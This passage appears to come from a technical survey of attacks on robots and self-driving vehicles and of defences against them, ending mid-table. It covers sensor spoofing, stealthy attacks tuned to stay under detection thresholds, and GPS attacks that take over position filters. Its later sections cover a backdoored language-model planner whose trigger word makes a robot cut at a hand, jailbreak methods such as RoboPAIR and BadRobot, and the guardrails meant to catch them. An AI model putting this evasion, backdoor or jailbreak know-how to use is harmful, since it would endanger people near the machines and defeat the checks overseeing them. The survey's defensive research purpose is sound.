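Their results come from industrial plants, where operators may have minutes to respond. There is less time on the road, so an attack small enough to tolerate in a water tank could be dangerous in traffic. For example, a sideways speed error of 0.15 m/s puts a vehicle half a metre off centre in just over three seconds if nothing else corrects its position.

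### Tests on drones and rovers

*Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2018) applied the approach to 11 machines, including four-rotor and six-rotor drones and ground rovers. The paper calls the predicted relationships control invariants. Its model covers a drone and its controller together, whereas an ordinary motion model predicts how the drone responds to its rotors. The combined model can therefore predict the roll angle that should follow from the one commanded by the navigation software.

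To build the model, they send a vehicle on a few test missions and record its targets and movements. They then fit the unknown numbers in a template, using one template for all four-rotor drones and another for rovers. They approximate the controller with a textbook design, so they don't need the manufacturer's source code. Finally, they insert the checking code into the main control loop of the compiled program.

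The detector adds up the differences between predicted and measured motion over a fixed window, then resets to zero. Choi and colleagues choose the window's length from the largest time lag between the model and the real vehicle during the test missions. They set the threshold at the largest total error seen within a window. For the roll angle of one commercial four-rotor drone, this gave a window of 2.6 seconds and a threshold of 91 degrees of accumulated error. An attack that keeps the drone's readings wrong should push the total error past the threshold, but a brief gust of wind should not.

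In one test case, sound aimed at a drone's gyroscope made the controller correct tilts that had not happened, and the drone swung from side to side and crashed. The predicted roll angle swung far less than the measured one, and the detector looks for this mismatch. Across the 11 vehicles, the detector caught false sensor signals, false motor signals and corrupted controller settings. It added less than 2.3% to the running time and produced no false alarms in normal operation.

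The absence of false alarms is limited evidence of reliability, because the threshold was based on the worst error in normal test missions. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that unusual manoeuvres or severe disturbances would set off the alarm. They also exclude attacks on computer vision, so the method would not protect the vehicle from an adversarial patch or the arm from a picture of a decoy.

A more serious limitation is that Choi and colleagues assume the attacker has no access to the control program and doesn't know at least one of three things: the vehicle's physical properties, its controller settings or its current commands. Such an attacker can't calculate a false reading that closely matches the prediction. But Choi and colleagues built their models without source code, using a template from the published literature and a few missions, and an attacker who buys the same drone could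 do much the same. The current commands are harder to learn from outside, though they are easy to guess when a vehicle is cruising along a straight road.

Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman (2019), in *Out of Control*, designed attacks to evade detectors that use models of a vehicle's control, and tested them on simulated vehicles, a real drone and a real rover. The detectors missed these stealthy attacks, which could make a vehicle crash or miss its target by a wide margin. Their expanded study, *Stealthy Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles Protected by Control-based Intrusion Detection Techniques* (2020), reached the same conclusion. Control invariants catch attackers who disturb a vehicle without knowing its model well, but an attacker who knows the model can stay below the detection threshold and still cause serious harm.

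A more accurate model of motion reduces how much an attacker can alter sensor readings without being detected. SAVIOR, a detector published in 2020, replaces the linear approximation with non-linear equations of motion and applies a cumulative-sum test to the residuals. The non-linear equations should help most in fast turns, where a linear model is least accurate. SAVIOR narrows the gap between normal error and the alarm threshold but cannot eliminate it.

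*Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (Bonczek and Bezzo, 2020) looks for patterns in residuals, the differences between measured and predicted values, that stay below the alarm threshold. Ordinary noise produces a mix of large and small residuals, but an attacker pushing a machine steadily off course is likely to keep them near the threshold. The detector compares each residual's squared size with a reference value, adding one to a counter if it is above and subtracting one if it is below. If the reference is the median during normal operation, the results without an attack resemble a series of coin tosses, and the chance of ten in a row landing above the median is about one in a thousand.

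They combine this with a cumulative-sum test, which limits how large the errors can get, and tested the combination in simulations of a ground vehicle. The combination makes a constant offset much easier to detect. But squaring the residual removes its direction. An attacker could keep the usual mix of large and small errors but give them all the same direction, and the counter would behave as usual. With Gaussian noise, the average error would still be about 0.8 standard deviations, close to the smallest allowance that the cumulative-sum test can use. A second counter that tracks the direction of each error would catch this version of the attack.

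How well an attacker can exploit any of these gaps also depends on the sensor. A stealthy attack needs fine control over the false reading, which loud sound aimed at a gyroscope may not provide. Counterfeit satellite signals can provide it, and Bonczek and Bezzo cite a demonstration in which researchers used them to draw a yacht slowly off its route. If only one sensor gives false readings, comparing it with the others can expose a drift that its own residual does not show.

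### Changing the machine's motion to expose an attack

Unlike the detectors described so far, some defences alter the machine's motion to make false readings easier to detect, though this can reduce performance to some extent.

Chamanbaz and colleagues make the machine's motion more predictable. Their controller plans several steps ahead and must then keep the later motion close to that plan. A cumulative-sum test checks the residual, which is the difference between the measured motion and the earlier plan. Allowing only a small deviation from the plan leaves an attacker little room, but it also restricts how the controller can respond when conditions change. They tested this in a simulation of two connected water tanks, assuming that the attacker could falsify the commands or the readings but never both at once.

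Physical watermarking, a method associated with the control researchers Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli, adds a small random signal to the commands. The detector has a copy of the signal and checks for its effect in the sensor readings. The method is aimed particularly at replay attacks, in which an attacker records sensor readings during normal operation and plays them back later. If the vehicle is cruising at a steady speed, an old recording of steady cruising may match the predictions perfectly, but it will not contain the effects of the current random signal.

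Suppose the vehicle's controller secretly adds or subtracts 0.1 m/s² of acceleration at random at each check. With 10 checks a second, each change in acceleration alters the speed by only 0.01 m/s. If the measured change in speed has a random error of about 0.05 m/s, a single reading is too noisy to show the effect. The detector multiplies each measured change by +1 if the controller added acceleration and by −1 if it subtracted, then sums the results. The vehicle's response adds up in proportion to the number of checks, while the typical total of independent random errors grows only with the square root of that number. After 225 checks, or 22.5 seconds, the response totals 2.25 m/s and the typical random error 0.75 m/s. A replayed recording would produce only the random error.

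That is too slow to prevent many collisions. A watermark 10 times as strong would give a similarly clear result in three checks, but passengers would feel the vehicle jerk by 1 m/s² several times a second. In the household arm, a strong watermark would make the hand tremble as it carried a cup. Engineers often measure a controller's error as the square of its deviation from the target. For a linear system, the error a watermark adds grows with the square of its strength. Making the watermark 10 times as strong therefore adds 100 times as much error, while cutting the detection time by a factor of about 100.

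Watermarking also does little against someone who adds a small offset to live readings. If the attacker adds 0.15 m/s to the true speed, the reading still rises and falls with the secret signal, so the detector still finds the watermark. An attacker who can read the final commands can calculate the watermark's effect and include it in a forged reading. The household arm receives its motion commands over a network, so it would have to generate the watermark on board, after they arrive. Even then, an attacker with root access to the arm's computer could read the watermark.

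## Cross-checking sensors and looking again

A residual test cannot check a pedestrian's position, so that kind of reading needs a second source of evidence, usually another sensor. In a cross-check, two sensors measure the same fact by different physical means, and software raises an alarm if they disagree by more than their normal errors allow. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) gives an example. If a vehicle's satellite position changes at a different rate from the one its wheel sensor reports, one of the two is faulty or under attack. The different physical means make the check useful because a counterfeit radio signal can shift the satellite position but has no effect on the wheels.

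### Blending readings or looking for contradictions

Most self-driving vehicles already combine several sensors, but usually to improve accuracy. Sensor fusion blends their readings into one estimate that should be more accurate than any single reading. Suppose lidar, matched against a stored map, puts the small road vehicle at the centre of its lane with a typical error of 10 cm. Satellite positioning puts it 1 m to the left with a typical error of 20 cm. The standard method weights each reading by one over the square of its typical error, so the lidar counts four times as much and the fused position is 20 cm left of centre.

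A cross-check would compare the two readings instead of fusing them. Their errors combine to about 22 cm, so a gap of 1 m is roughly four and a half times the normal size and almost certainly means that something is wrong. The fused figure of 20 cm looks unremarkable and hides the contradiction.

Fusion software usually includes a one-shot residual test and discards any reading that fails it. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) examined how well this protects the positioning software in Apollo, Baidu's self-driving platform. The software fuses satellite positioning, lidar and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. Fusion helped against false satellite signals most of the time. Even in an analysis of the worst an attacker could do, the estimated position moved by less than half a metre in 71% of the results. In a few cases, though, the error grew exponentially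 to more than 2 metres, and the software began rejecting its other sources. Shen and colleagues call this a take-over effect.

It happens because the filter's tolerance depends on its own confidence. In one dimension, the filter accepts a reading z if

(z − x)² / (P + R) ≤ 3.84

where x is the current estimate, P is the filter's figure for its own squared error and R is the squared error of the sensor. It then moves the estimate by a fraction P/(P + R) of the difference.

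If satellite readings are accurate to 10 cm and the filter's estimated error is 5 cm, the filter accepts a false reading up to 22 cm from its position estimate and moves the estimate by a fifth of that distance, about 4 cm. On a stretch of road where the estimated error has risen to 30 cm, the filter accepts a false reading 62 cm away and moves the estimate by 56 cm. Accepting that reading also lowers the estimated error to about 9.5 cm. If the lidar, also accurate to 10 cm, then gives the true position, the filter discards it because it is 56 cm from the estimate and the filter now accepts only readings within 27 cm.

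An attacker cannot control when the filter becomes uncertain, but can wait until it does. On six recorded drives, an attack lasting up to two minutes could shift the estimated position enough to send the vehicle off the road in at least 97% of attempts, and onto the wrong side in at least 91.3%. Successful attacks took less than 35 seconds on average. These figures assume the best attack settings for each drive. When Shen and colleagues chose the settings in advance, success fell to 84.2% and 80.7% respectively. The attacker also has to follow the vehicle and track its position accurately. Obstacle detection would not have kept the vehicle on the road, because systems of this type rely on the positioning software for that.

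A camera that detects lane markings can measure the vehicle's distance from the lane's edge without a map or satellites. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) proposes checking the fused position against this measurement. The check is weak at junctions and on unmarked roads. But the attacker has to wait for the filter to become uncertain, so can rarely time an attack for such places, and 99.2% of the attempts were on roads with markings. That figure measures how often the check would have had markings to use, and it doesn't account for an attacker who also interferes with the camera.

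Lidar can also supply the false data. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) showed that laser interference could shift the position that a machine calculates by matching successive lidar scans, even in cities and buildings with plenty of features to match. Their defence compares the result with dead reckoning, which estimates movement from the inertial sensors alone. They report that it detected the attacks accurately and reduced the resulting drift. Inertial sensors need no outside signal, so they can help detect laser interference or false satellite signals. Their error accumulates, however, so the comparison has to tolerate some drift. Sound can also disturb a gyroscope, so no sensor on the vehicle can serve as the trusted reference for all the others.

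### A phantom obstacle

A vehicle's lidar may report a car 7 m ahead while its camera shows an empty road. Someone may be aiming a laser at the lidar to create a false reading, or the car may be real and the camera's vision model may have missed it because of glare, darkness or an adversarial patch. The disagreement is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which sensor is wrong.

A vehicle must still decide whether to brake when its two sensors disagree. If it brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker can stop it by fooling one sensor. If it brakes only when both do, fooling one sensor is enough to hide a real obstacle. Adding radar as a third sensor allows a majority vote, which forces the attacker to fool two sensors at once, provided that the three don't share a weakness.

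*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) found that simple lidar spoofing succeeded less than 5% of the time against several networks that combine camera and lidar data, even without any special defence. Multi-sensor fusion is less reliable against more sophisticated attacks, and Li and colleagues list its fragility among the field's overlooked problems.

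Another way to break the tie is to check whether the lidar's reading is physically possible. A lidar beam stops at the first solid surface it meets, so a solid car leaves an empty shadow behind it. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) found that three leading types of detection network had not learned this rule. A real car close ahead produces about 2,000 lidar points, but around 60 false ones were enough to make the networks report a car about 80% of the time. The networks had learned that a car can appear as a few scattered points when another vehicle is blocking the view, but they did not check whether anything was blocking it.

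Sun and colleagues built a defence called CARLO that applies the rule to every car the network reports. It has two tests:

- The free-space test divides the reported car's bounding box into small cells and calculates the share that laser beams have crossed. Beams cannot cross most of a real car, but they pass through most of a fake one.
- The penetration test looks at all the points in the direction of the box and calculates the share that lie behind it. If many do, the beams have gone through the supposed car.

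The free-space test separates real cars from fakes more cleanly than the penetration test, but it took about 100 ms per car, compared with 5 ms. That is as long as the vehicle's whole perception update. CARLO therefore runs the faster test first and uses the slower one only for doubtful cases, which brought the average down to 8.5 ms per car. Checking ten cars one after another would still take most of the time of one update.

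CARLO cut the attack's average success rate to 5.5%. At least 99.5% of the objects it rejected were fakes, and the real cars it rejected by mistake were all at least 40 m away. Most of these tests inserted false points into recorded scans, and only preliminary trials used a real laser. Sun and colleagues also tested CARLO against an attacker who knew about it and tried to make the network draw a smaller box around the fake car, leaving less empty space to find. The attack failed, but it could only shift the false points as a group, so the test showed little about what other informed attackers could do.

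Later work found larger gaps. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion* reports that CARLO gave almost no protection against fakes beyond the 5 to 8 m used in the original tests, and that an attacker could make it dismiss a real vehicle as a fake. *You Can't See Me* (2022), which studied attacks that remove real obstacles from a scan, found that CARLO did not stop them and sometimes discarded genuine detections. If a check can delete obstacles, an attacker can use it to hide real ones, so it would be safer for the vehicle to slow down for a doubtful obstacle and keep it on the list until other evidence rules it out.

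*Navigating Threats* (2024) describes a defence that reverses the shadow rule to find hidden objects, since an unexplained shadow suggests that something solid is there. In another defence it describes, nearby vehicles share their scans to expose discrepancies. This gives a vehicle a viewpoint that the attacker's laser may not reach, but the vehicle then has to trust messages from unknown vehicles.

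### Sensors that test their own echoes

Lidar, radar and ultrasonic sensors are active sensors, which send out a signal and measure what comes back. Shoukry and colleagues developed PyCRA (physical challenge-response authentication), in which an active sensor checks its readings by randomly varying its signal and testing whether the response matches. In the simplest case, the sensor briefly stops transmitting. The echo should stop too, so if a signal still arrives, somebody else is sending it.

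An attacker can watch for the silence and stop transmitting too, but no physical hardware responds instantly. PyCRA relies on this delay and makes no assumption about the attacker's computing power. If the sensor takes measurements quickly enough, it detects the false signal before the attacker can switch it off. Shoukry and colleagues lengthen the delay by adding a "confusion phase", in which the sensor's signal is so weak relative to the background noise that the attacker takes longer to notice a change.

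The principle resembles the physical watermark, but the random signal is in the sensor's output rather than the machine's motion, so passengers don't feel it. Shoukry and colleagues tested it on radio-frequency tag readers and on magnetic sensors, the kind that measure wheel speed. In their simulation of a car braking on ice, one false wheel-speed reading made the anti-lock brakes respond wrongly, and the car skidded off the road.

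The same idea can make phantom obstacles harder to create. Light travels to an object 15 cm away and back in a nanosecond, so a false echo that arrives 10 nanoseconds late appears 1.5 m too far away. An attacker who wants a fake car to appear closer to the lidar than their own equipment must send the false echo before the real pulse reaches them, so they have to predict when the lidar will fire. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) lists early proposals to randomise the direction and shape of lidar pulses, though their inventors conceded that these did not meet every requirement for a practical defence. Some newer lidars randomise the timing of their pulses or give each pulse a recognisable signature.

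Such measures make a convincing fake car much harder to produce, but an attacker may only want to blind the lidar. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), flooding the receiver with laser pulses can turn a scan into almost random noise, and existing countermeasures still leave the vehicle at risk of missing a pedestrian. The paper's method attempts to recover the scene from the full record of light reaching the receiver, which contains more information than the list of points that lidars normally produce. Jamming abruptly changes the density of points, so the vehicle can detect the attack even if it can't locate the pedestrian.

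PyCRA assumes that the attacker has no access to the sensor's hardware or software. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) studies malware inside the lidar, which breaks that assumption. PyCRA also assumes that the object being measured is genuine, so a cardboard box left in the road would pass the test because its echo is real. Ordinary cameras cannot use the scheme because they are passive sensors, which only receive light.

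### Moving to get another view

A robot can also move its camera and look again. An adversarial patch that fools a vision model from the front may fail from the side, and a second view may show parts of the object that the patch doesn't cover. In *Embodied Active Defense*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a system to choose its next view to counter such patches.

It has two parts. A perception model combines the latest image with what it has retained from earlier ones, and produces an answer and an updated internal summary of the scene. A policy model uses that summary to decide how to turn the camera. In theory, the best next view is the one that most reduces uncertainty about the answer y:

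H(y | earlier views) − H(y | earlier views and the new one)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If the household arm's vision model gives equal odds that an object is a cup or a bottle, H is 1 bit. If a view from the left would change the odds to nine to one, H would fall to 0.47, so that view would provide 0.53 bits of information.

Uncertainty alone is an unreliable guide, because an effective patch can make a model confident in a wrong answer. Training therefore penalises wrong answers on images that contain patches. Wu and colleagues trained with patches of random noise so that the system would not learn to recognise one specific attack.

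The main test was face recognition in simulation, with patches covering 8% of the image and up to four views. One patch, optimised to work across a range of angles, let an impostor pass as someone else 89% of the time against an undefended system and 7.2% of the time against the defended one. The defence also slightly raised accuracy on ordinary faces. Random camera movements defeated most patches designed for a single view, but the multi-angle patch still succeeded 77% of the time. Most of the protection against that patch came from the learned choice of view and the way the system combined views.

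Wu and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knew about the defence and optimised the patch against many possible camera movements. The attack succeeded in 8.3% of attempts at impersonation and 22.1% of attempts to prevent a correct match. The defence was less effective in simulated street scenes with patches on billboards. The attacks reduced a standard detection score from 46.6 to between 30.6 and 34.2, and the defence brought it back to a little over 39, recovering about half of the loss.

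The policy planned only one step ahead, so it sometimes returned to views it had already seen. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with a successor, REIN-EAD, which plans up to 16 steps ahead. It learns by trial and error, so it can train in simulators that the first system could not use. It also trains on patches optimised in advance to fool the vision model.

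REIN-EAD's strongest result was in a driving simulator, with a patch on the side of each of 41 types of vehicle. The attacks cut the detection score from 81 to between 28 and 39, but REIN-EAD kept it at 82 or above. The most successful adaptive attack on face recognition worked 14.4% of the time, compared with 22.1% against the original system. On everyday objects, an adaptive attack succeeded 29% of the time. This was a lower rate than for any rival defence in the comparison, but it is still a risk if an attacker can try several objects.

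All of these results come from simulation, where turning a camera takes no time. If the household arm needs half a second to move its wrist camera and take a picture, four views take two seconds and 16 take eight. This delay is acceptable before picking up a bottle that might contain bleach, but not before every grasp. The road vehicle can't circle a suspicious object, but it gets new views as it drives. At 10 m/s, with one perception update every 100 ms, it travels 4 m in the time it takes to get four views.

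### Comparing an arm's images with its joints

Another view does not help if the attacker has tampered with the video on its way to the model. A false pattern added to the video stays in the picture wherever the camera points, and a recording can show a scene that no longer exists. The arm's joint sensors offer a separate way to check the video. If they show that the arm has moved 10 cm to the left, the gripper should have moved by a matching amount in the image.

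Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActFovea*, built a defence on this comparison. It sits between a VLA and the robot, and requires no changes to the VLA. Each time the VLA produces an action chunk, ActFovea goes through the following steps:

1. It uses the joint angles and recent actions to calculate where the gripper should appear in each camera image and the path it should follow.
2. It locates the gripper in the actual image and compares its position, direction and distance moved with the prediction. It also checks whether images are late or repeated, and whether the joints moved as commanded.
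3. It combines these comparisons into a risk score between 0 and 1, and uses the pattern of mismatches to classify the disturbance.
4. If it judges the disturbance recoverable, it prepares one or more corrected images and asks the VLA for a new action chunk based on them.
5. It checks each resulting chunk for abrupt, oversized or drifting motion before allowing the arm to carry it out, sometimes at reduced speed or for fewer steps.

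Whether a disturbance is recoverable depends on whether enough current information survives. A semi-transparent overlay leaves part of the original image visible. If the overlay has colour value Q and opacity α, then a pixel whose true value is X appears as P = (1 − α)X + αQ. ActFovea estimates Q and α by comparing the image with an earlier clean one, and solves for X:

X = (P − αQ) / (1 − α)

If the true value is 100, the overlay value is 200 and the opacity is 0.5, the camera image shows 150 and the formula returns 100. At an opacity of 0.9, the division multiplies any error in P by 10. If the overlay is fully opaque, the formula fails because nothing of the original remains.

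ActFovea can also correct for video that is consistently a few frames late, because the images still arrive in order and can be shifted to match the joint readings. If the same frame keeps repeating while the arm moves, there is no current view to recover, so ActFovea stops the task and halts the arm. It leaves the gripper as it was so that the arm does not drop what it is holding.

Yu and colleagues tested ActFovea with the VLA π0 on 40 simulated tabletop tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, with 2,000 attempts per condition. They compared it with simpler measures, including making the VLA replan more often and pausing the arm whenever its images were old or repeated.

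| Disturbance | π0 alone | Replanning more often | Pausing on old images | ActFovea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 91.7% | 93.1% | 93.8% |
| Gradual drift added to the motions | 83.1% | 89.9% | 84.9% | 90.1% |
| Images three frames late | 76.2% | 70.7% | 0.0% | 86.0% |
| Semi-transparent overlay | 49.3% | 32.4% | 48.5% | 90.3% |

The gain with the overlay is by far the largest. Under delay, the improvement of 9.8 percentage points recovers about 60% of the loss the delay caused. Against drift, replanning more often did almost as well as ActFovea and is much simpler. With the overlay, however, replanning more often made π0 worse, possibly because the arm used the corrupted image more often.

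In the frozen-image test, ActFovea halted the arm in all 2,000 attempts, within two motion steps of detecting the problem. Without the halt, the arm continued for an average of 259 steps after detection. Yu and colleagues call this a safe failure, but they mean only that the arm stops moving and don't guarantee that it avoids collisions. Whether stopping is the right response depends on what the arm is doing.

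### What an informed attacker could do to ActFovea

The tests used four fixed types of disturbance, and ActFovea has a procedure for each. It received no labels identifying the type, but nobody adjusted the disturbances to evade it. The results therefore show that it handles these four types well, though they are much weaker evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who had studied it.

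In the overlay test, ActFovea took its reference image from a short period of clean video at the start. An attacker who tampered with the video before the task began would leave ActFovea without that reference. The repair formula would not work on an opaque overlay, although ActFovea might still detect the overlay and limit the arm's motion.

A more basic difficulty is that the comparison with the joints mainly checks the gripper. An attacker could leave the gripper's image alone and change the appearance of something else on the table. The arm would then move as predicted, but towards the wrong object. A printed patch on a real parcel causes the same problem without any tampering, because it moves through the image as a real object should. Looking from another angle might expose the patch, so the two approaches would complement each other.

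ActFovea also depends on the joint readings being correct, and an attacker who controls both the cameras and the joint sensors can make them agree. Its threat model excludes disturbances introduced after it has checked the motion. An attacker who only wants to stop the arm can do so easily, since a frozen image stopped it every time.

A stronger test would give the attacker ActFovea's code and settings and let them search for the false images that do the most harm while keeping the risk score low. Urbina and colleagues' metric of damage against false alarms would suit this test too.

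## Checking instructions and plans before the robot carries them out

Accurate sensors don't protect a robot whose planner has given it a harmful list of steps. The usual defence is a guardrail, a separate module that inspects an agent's instructions, plans or actions and can block them. Dangerous plans are difficult to catch because the request can sound innocent and each step can look harmless on its own.

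### How a harmless request becomes a harmful plan

A language-model planner might turn "cut the apple" into a list of steps: find the apple, put it on the board, find the knife, pick up the knife, cut the apple. The robot acts only on this list, so an attacker who has tampered with the planner can change the steps without changing the request.

In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) at Binghamton University demonstrated this with a backdoor. They report that the compromised planner produced normal plans until a trigger word appeared in the request. In simulation, one trigger made it plan to cut a person's hand in 100% of attempts. *Popular Science* describes a run on a real robot, which placed an apple on a cutting board next to a plastic hand, picked up a plastic knife and cut at the hand. The request was about an apple and had two extra letters at the end, so a filter for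 violent language would not have caught it.

A filter that read the plan could have caught the problem more easily, because "cut hand" is alarming in any context. Other plans are harmful even though no single step is alarming. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later serves coffee in it. Pouring the bleach might be the start of some cleaning, and serving coffee is routine, but the combination is dangerous. A long plan may put many unrelated steps between the two. In another example, a robot puts medicine in a box and then throws the box away.

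### Asking a language model to judge each step

PROTEA, the Binghamton team's defence, uses a second language model as a judge. It first removes objects the plan doesn't involve from the scene description. It then goes through the plan one action at a time, giving the judge the action, the earlier actions and the current state of the relevant objects. If the judge approves, another call to a language model predicts how the action will change the scene, and PROTEA stores the result for the next step. By the time the judge checks the step involving the coffee, the stored description should show that the cup contains bleach.

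To test PROTEA, Altaweel and colleagues wrote 91 harmful behaviours and inserted them into ordinary plans from a household simulator. In the hardest plans, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. They compared PROTEA with a simpler method that shows the judge the whole plan and the whole scene at once. Precision is the share of flagged plans that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious plans that the judge flagged.

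| Judge | Precision, whole plan | Precision, step by step | Recall, whole plan | Recall, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 80.7% | 94.0% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 75.4% | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 68.9% | 95.5% | 94.6% |

For these three models, checking step by step caught almost no additional attacks and raised many more false alarms. The judges treated actions such as walking towards a bin as suspicious before the robot had thrown anything away, and wasteful actions such as discarding clean towels as malicious. Stepwise checking did help weaker judges such as Phi-4, which caught only 50.7% of malicious plans when it read each plan whole and substantially more when it checked them step by step. Removing irrelevant objects also helped the weaker judges, by up to about 30% on the harder plans. This needs only one judgement per plan, while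 the full method needs about 40 model calls for a 20-step plan.

Shiqi Zhang, one of the researchers, called PROTEA "reasonably accurate", according to Popular Science. That is fair for a test set with many malicious plans, but in a home, where attacks are rare, a much smaller share of the plans it flagged would be malicious. If one plan in a thousand were malicious, a judge that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless plans would raise about 50 false alarms for every real attack.

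### RoboGuard: rules written for the current scene

A language model makes the final decision in PROTEA. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoboGuard, which uses a language model only to write rules that conventional software then enforces. RoboGuard starts with general instructions from the robot's designer, such as not to harm people. While the robot operates, the language model combines these with a map of nearby objects and places, and writes specific constraints for that scene. The model never receives the user's request, so a jailbreak aimed at the planner cannot make it omit a constraint.

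The constraints are in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. G means "always", F "eventually", U "until" and ! "not", and an arrow means "implies". A rule for the household arm might be:

G( pour(bleach, cup) → ( !serve(cup) U wash(cup) ) )

Whenever the arm pours bleach into the cup, it must not serve the cup until it has washed the cup. The U operator also requires the arm to wash the cup eventually.

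To check a plan, the software converts the formula into an automaton, which moves between states as it reads the steps in order. This rule needs three states: clean, contaminated and violated. The automaton starts in the clean state. Pouring bleach into the cup moves the automaton to the contaminated state, and washing the cup returns it to the clean state. Serving the cup while it is contaminated moves the automaton permanently to the violated state. A plan passes only if the automaton finishes in the clean state.

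| Step | Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | pick_up(bleach) | clean |
| 2 | pour(bleach, cup) | contaminated |
| 3 | put_down(bleach) | contaminated |
| 4 | wipe(table) | contaminated |
| 5 | pour(coffee, cup) | contaminated |
| 6 | serve(cup) | violated |

The plan fails, and adding a hundred harmless steps between the bleach and the coffee would not change that, because the automaton stays in the contaminated state until the arm washes the cup. The plan would pass if the planner inserted wash(cup) after step 4, but it would still fail if the planner stopped after step 5, because that would leave a contaminated cup on the table.

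Ravichandran and colleagues prove that this stage always returns a plan that satisfies the constraints, whatever the planner proposed. The proof doesn't cover whether the constraints are the right ones. An attacker could have the arm pour the bleach into a jug and then from the jug into the cup, which this rule doesn't mention. A false label could also make the arm record the bleach as water, so the rule wouldn't apply. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that RoboGuard needs an accurate model of the world.

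RoboGuard was tested on a wheeled robot, in simulation and in real buildings. In simulation, RoboPAIR, an automated method of writing jailbreaks, made the unguarded planner produce harmful plans in 92.3% of attempts, and RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%. When the attacker could see the guardrail's constraints and map, and adapt to them, the rate was 5.2%. On the real robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful requests. It also let every safe task through, although these were simple requests such as counting chairs.

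The remaining failures came from missing or unsuitable constraints, for example when the language model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. Step-by-step reasoning helped the model write better constraints. When Ravichandran and colleagues removed this reasoning, the attack success rate in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

### AgentSpec: rules written in advance

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small programming language for rules that a person normally writes before the robot starts work. Each rule has three main parts:

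- The trigger is an event, such as the robot being about to throw something.
- The check is a condition, such as the object being fragile.
- The enforcement is the response. The robot can stop, ask the user for approval, carry out a different action or ask a language model to reconsider.

The same structure works for the road vehicle. Detecting a pedestrian could trigger a check that compares the distance to an obstacle with a minimum.

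These rules take milliseconds to run and are easy to inspect, and clever wording in a request cannot change them. But they cover only the dangers their writer anticipated. A rule about fragile objects, for example, does not cover bleach in a cup. Wang, Poskitt and Sun also asked OpenAI's o1 model to write rules from a few examples. Its rules for household robots identified 70.96% of the risks, so generating rules automatically reduces the work but still misses some risks.

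The AgentSpec paper reports that its method eliminated all hazardous actions in tests based on SafeAgentBench, a collection of safe and unsafe household tasks. Other researchers who used the same collection found far less protection.

### RoboSafe: a new check for every action

*RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guardrail that uses a vision-language model to write new rules as the robot works. The guardrail runs these rules as short pieces of code, and checks every action in two ways before the robot carries it out.

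The forward check tests whether an action is safe in the current scene. For example, turning on a microwave is safe if it contains food but dangerous if it contains a metal fork. The guardrail lists the visible objects and their properties, finds the most relevant examples in its memory of safe and risky situations, and generates conditions to test. If any condition indicates danger, the guardrail blocks the action.

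The backward check looks at recent actions. At the start of a task, the vision-language model identifies which actions must happen in a particular order. It may require the robot to remove the fork before turning on the microwave, or to turn off a stove within two steps of turning it on. If the robot misses such a step, the guardrail inserts it before the original plan continues.

In *RoboSafe*'s simulated tests, three types of agent carried out an average of 84.11% of hazardous tasks without the guardrail and 4.78% with it. The guardrail also reduced completion of safe tasks from 96.22% to 89.00%. The backward check was less successful. On long tasks with ordering requirements, the share of safe plans rose from 10.00% to 36.67%, which left most plans unsafe or incomplete.

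*RoboSafe* also tested AgentSpec, which reduced the share of hazardous tasks carried out from 84.11% to about 66%. The rules may account for the difference from AgentSpec's own results, since someone who knows which hazards a test contains can write a rule for each.

### Six guardrails on the same agent

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, made a more direct comparison by attaching six guardrails to the same simulated household robot. They took 300 safe and 300 unsafe tasks from SafeAgentBench. The unsafe tasks covered ten types of risk, including fire, electric shock and poisoning. GPT-4o was the planner in the main tests, which they repeated with DeepSeek-V3.2.

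They disguised the unsafe requests with five attacks. Three were versions of BadRobot. One put the request in a fictional setting, another told the planner to list the steps even if it refused in words, and the third reworded the request to sound innocent. The fourth, POEX, used an optimisation method to find text that made the planner more likely to comply. In the fifth, RoboPAIR, a language model repeatedly revised the request based on the planner's responses.

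The test included RoboGuard, AgentSpec, RoboSafe, two learned classifiers (Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard) and MADRA, in which several language-model agents debate whether a request is safe. Wang and colleagues placed the classifiers at the perception stage, to check the request before planning began, and then at the planning stage, to check the finished plan. AgentSpec and RoboSafe worked at the control stage, checking each action just before the robot carried it out. Here "harm" is the share of unsafe tasks that ended in the harmful outcome, averaged over the five attacks. All the guardrails in the table take only text as input.

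| Guardrail | Stage | Harm, GPT-4o | Harm, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Safe tasks blocked, DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.74% | 41.91% | – |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Perception | 20.10% | 17.69% | 2.68% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Planning | 21.18% | 20.17% | 18.39% |
| EMBGuard | Perception | 19.72% | 17.47% | 18.06% |
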